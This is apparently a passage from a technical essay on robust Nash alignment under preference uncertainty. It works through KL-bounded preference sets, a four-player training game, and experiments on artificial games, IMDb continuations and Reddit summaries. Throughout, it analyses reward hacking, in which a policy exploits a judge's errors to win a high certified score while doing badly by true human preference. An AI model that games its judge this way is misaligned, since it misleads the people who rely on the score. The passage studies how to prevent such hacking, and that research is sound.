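Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, define S by its distance from the judge. Suppose the judge gives one response a probability p̂ of beating another, and the adversary changes this to p. The change costs

p·log(p/p̂) + (1 − p)·log((1 − p)/(1 − p̂))

This is the KL divergence, in nats, between two weighted coins. S contains every preference whose total divergence, summed over all pairs of responses to a prompt, is at most a radius ρ. The adversary can spread this divergence over many pairs or concentrate it all on one.

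Finding the worst opponent and the worst preference together is hard because the two choices interact. Ahmed and colleagues replace the fixed budget with a penalty γ on the adversary for each nat, which creates a four-player game. The policy and the player that sets γ try to raise the policy's payoff, while the opponent and the player that chooses the preference try to lower it. All four learn at once using a version of mirror descent that forecasts the next step, as in ONPO.

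The duality gap of this four-player game provably shrinks in proportion to 1/√T for the players' average strategies after T rounds. The gap measures how close the players are to solving their game. It depends on the judge, ρ and the penalty strength τ, but not on P*.

The replacement game's value can also be lower than the original's by up to ρ·γ_min, where γ_min is the smallest allowed value of the multiplier γ. The proof requires γ_min to be at least 1/(4τ), so with ρ = 0.2 and τ = 0.05 this bound is at least 1, as large as the whole range of win rates. An additional assumption about the best value of γ removes the error, but Ahmed and colleagues do not show that it holds in their experiments.

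### How large the radius has to be

A hack requires a large radius. Suppose the judge gives H a 90% chance of beating A, and the true figure is 5%. Moving 0.9 to 0.05 costs

0.05·log(0.05/0.9) + 0.95·log(0.95/0.1) ≈ 2.0 nats

for that one pair. In the full example, the judge is also wrong about B and H, so S contains P* only if ρ is at least about 3.75.

The next table gives the solution of the robust game with A and H as the only responses and no KL penalty. V is the certified win rate, and the last column shows the true win rate against "always A", the strongest opponent under P*.

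| ρ | Lowest win rate for H over A in S | Share of H | Certified win rate | True win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 79% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.4 | 55% | 100% | 50% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 46% | 93% | 46% | 8% |
| 1.0 | 31% | 73% | 36% | 17% |
| 2.0 | 5% | 53% | 26% | 26% |

Reversing the judge's verdict requires a radius of 0.51 nats. Below that radius, every preference in S favors H, so the policy always gives the hack and receives the best possible certificate, 50%. It has solved the robust game exactly, but its true gap is 0.9. The certificate is correct only in the last row, where S contains P*. A small gap in the robust game is therefore evidence about people's preferences only if S is large enough to include them.

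Even in the last row, the policy gives H more than half the time because, as in the example with y₃, the opponent may give H and S allows H to win. If the opponent could give only A, any radius above 0.51 would lead the policy to give A every time. Much of the hacking remains if the set is large but the opponent is unrestricted, or if the opponent is restricted but the set is too small.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that experts or users choose ρ, or that developers derive it from the amount of data. Deriving it from the amount of data accounts for noise in the labels. With 100 labels for a pair, a 95% confidence interval corresponds to a radius of about 0.02 nats, a hundredth of the radius the hack requires. More labels for familiar pairs would shrink the radius further but would not correct the judge's error on an unfamiliar pair.

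The penalty for changing a verdict also doesn't depend on how much evidence supports it. The penalty for reversing a 90% verdict is 0.51 nats whether the verdict is based on 10,000 comparisons or none. Gupta and colleagues made a similar objection to the KL penalty on the policy, and their own set avoids the problem by leaving the preference unconstrained where there are no data.

### What the robust policies achieved

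Ahmed and colleagues state that none of their experiments verifies the guarantees. The first experiment used 60 artificial games with three responses each. The preferences in each game formed a cycle with one narrow majority of 51.5% to 54% and two larger majorities of 75% to 90%. The adversary could reverse the narrow majority with a change of about 0.003 nats.

When the radius in training matched the radius in testing, the robust policy had a better worst case than an ordinary Nash policy for the judge's preference in all 60 games. The worst-case value improved by an average of 0.016 with ρ = 0.1 and 0.049 with ρ = 0.4, closing more than 90% of the distance to the best possible policy. These tests show that training nearly solved the robust game, but they do not show whether a real judge's errors would fit inside the radius.

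The second experiment used 8,000 opening sentences from film reviews on IMDb, with eight possible continuations for each. Three scoring rules stood in for groups of annotators who liked detailed, concise or balanced writing, and the average of the three served as the judge. Ahmed and colleagues then altered the judge's preference at random and compared the robust policy with the ordinary Nash policy under each altered version. The robust policy beat the Nash policy under 77% to 99% of the versions, depending on the radii. These percentages count altered versions, so one under which the robust policy wins 50.1% of comparisons counts as much as one under which it wins 90%. Random alterations are also easier to withstand than a consistent error that the policy has learned to exploit.

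In the third experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct learned to summarize Reddit posts with PairRM as the judge. Three larger language models compared the robust policy's summaries, at two training radii, with those of a model trained by Nash-MD. The robust policy won 58% to 73% of comparisons in five of the six results and 49% in the sixth. With a Bradley–Terry judge and two different starting models, its win rate ranged from 46% to 76% and was above half in 10 of 12 results.

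The radii in these runs were only 0.01 and 0.05 nats, averaged over sampled comparisons. If the adversary spread a budget of 0.05 evenly, it could lower a 90% verdict only to 79%. It could instead correct an error of 2.0 nats in 2.5% of comparisons, which might be enough while a hack is rare. But once the policy uses the hack often, the error affects far more comparisons than the budget can cover.

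The gains over Nash-MD may therefore have another cause. In all four pairs of summaries that Ahmed and colleagues print, the robust policy's summary is longer. The evaluators' preference for longer summaries could explain part of the result, though four examples are weak evidence, especially since the researchers chose them to show the evaluators disagreeing. The experiment also did not compare the trained policy with its base, so it doesn't test for hacking in the sense used here.

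### What caution costs

A larger radius protects against larger errors, but it can make the policy worse when the judge is nearly right. In the artificial games, the policy trained with ρ = 0.4 did worse than the ordinary Nash policy in every game when the actual changes to the preferences were limited to 0.05 nats. In the IMDb experiment, the smallest training radius in the main results gave the highest win rates at every testing radius. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that training with a larger radius brought no benefit against the changes they tested.

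The theory also requires a strong penalty unless the additional assumption holds. With ρ = 2.0, τ would have to be at least 10 to keep the error from the four-player replacement below 0.05. The earlier limit of e^(1/τ) means that the trained policy could then change the odds between two responses by at most 11% from the reference policy. Such a small change would make it hard for the policy to hack the judge, but also hard for it to learn anything from the judge.

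Restricting the opponent avoids some of this drawback, but it also makes the policy give up improvements that the data don't cover. The excellent answer G, for example, is as rare as H under the reference policy, and the judge prefers it to A 90% of the time. If S is wide enough to include the possibility that H loses to A, it also includes the possibility that G does, so a policy facing an opponent limited to A rejects both. With no doubt about the judge built into the game, the policy would accept both. To get a policy that accepts G and rejects H, developers need new evidence about those two answers, from human comparisons or, where answers are checkable, from a judge that commits to its own answer first.
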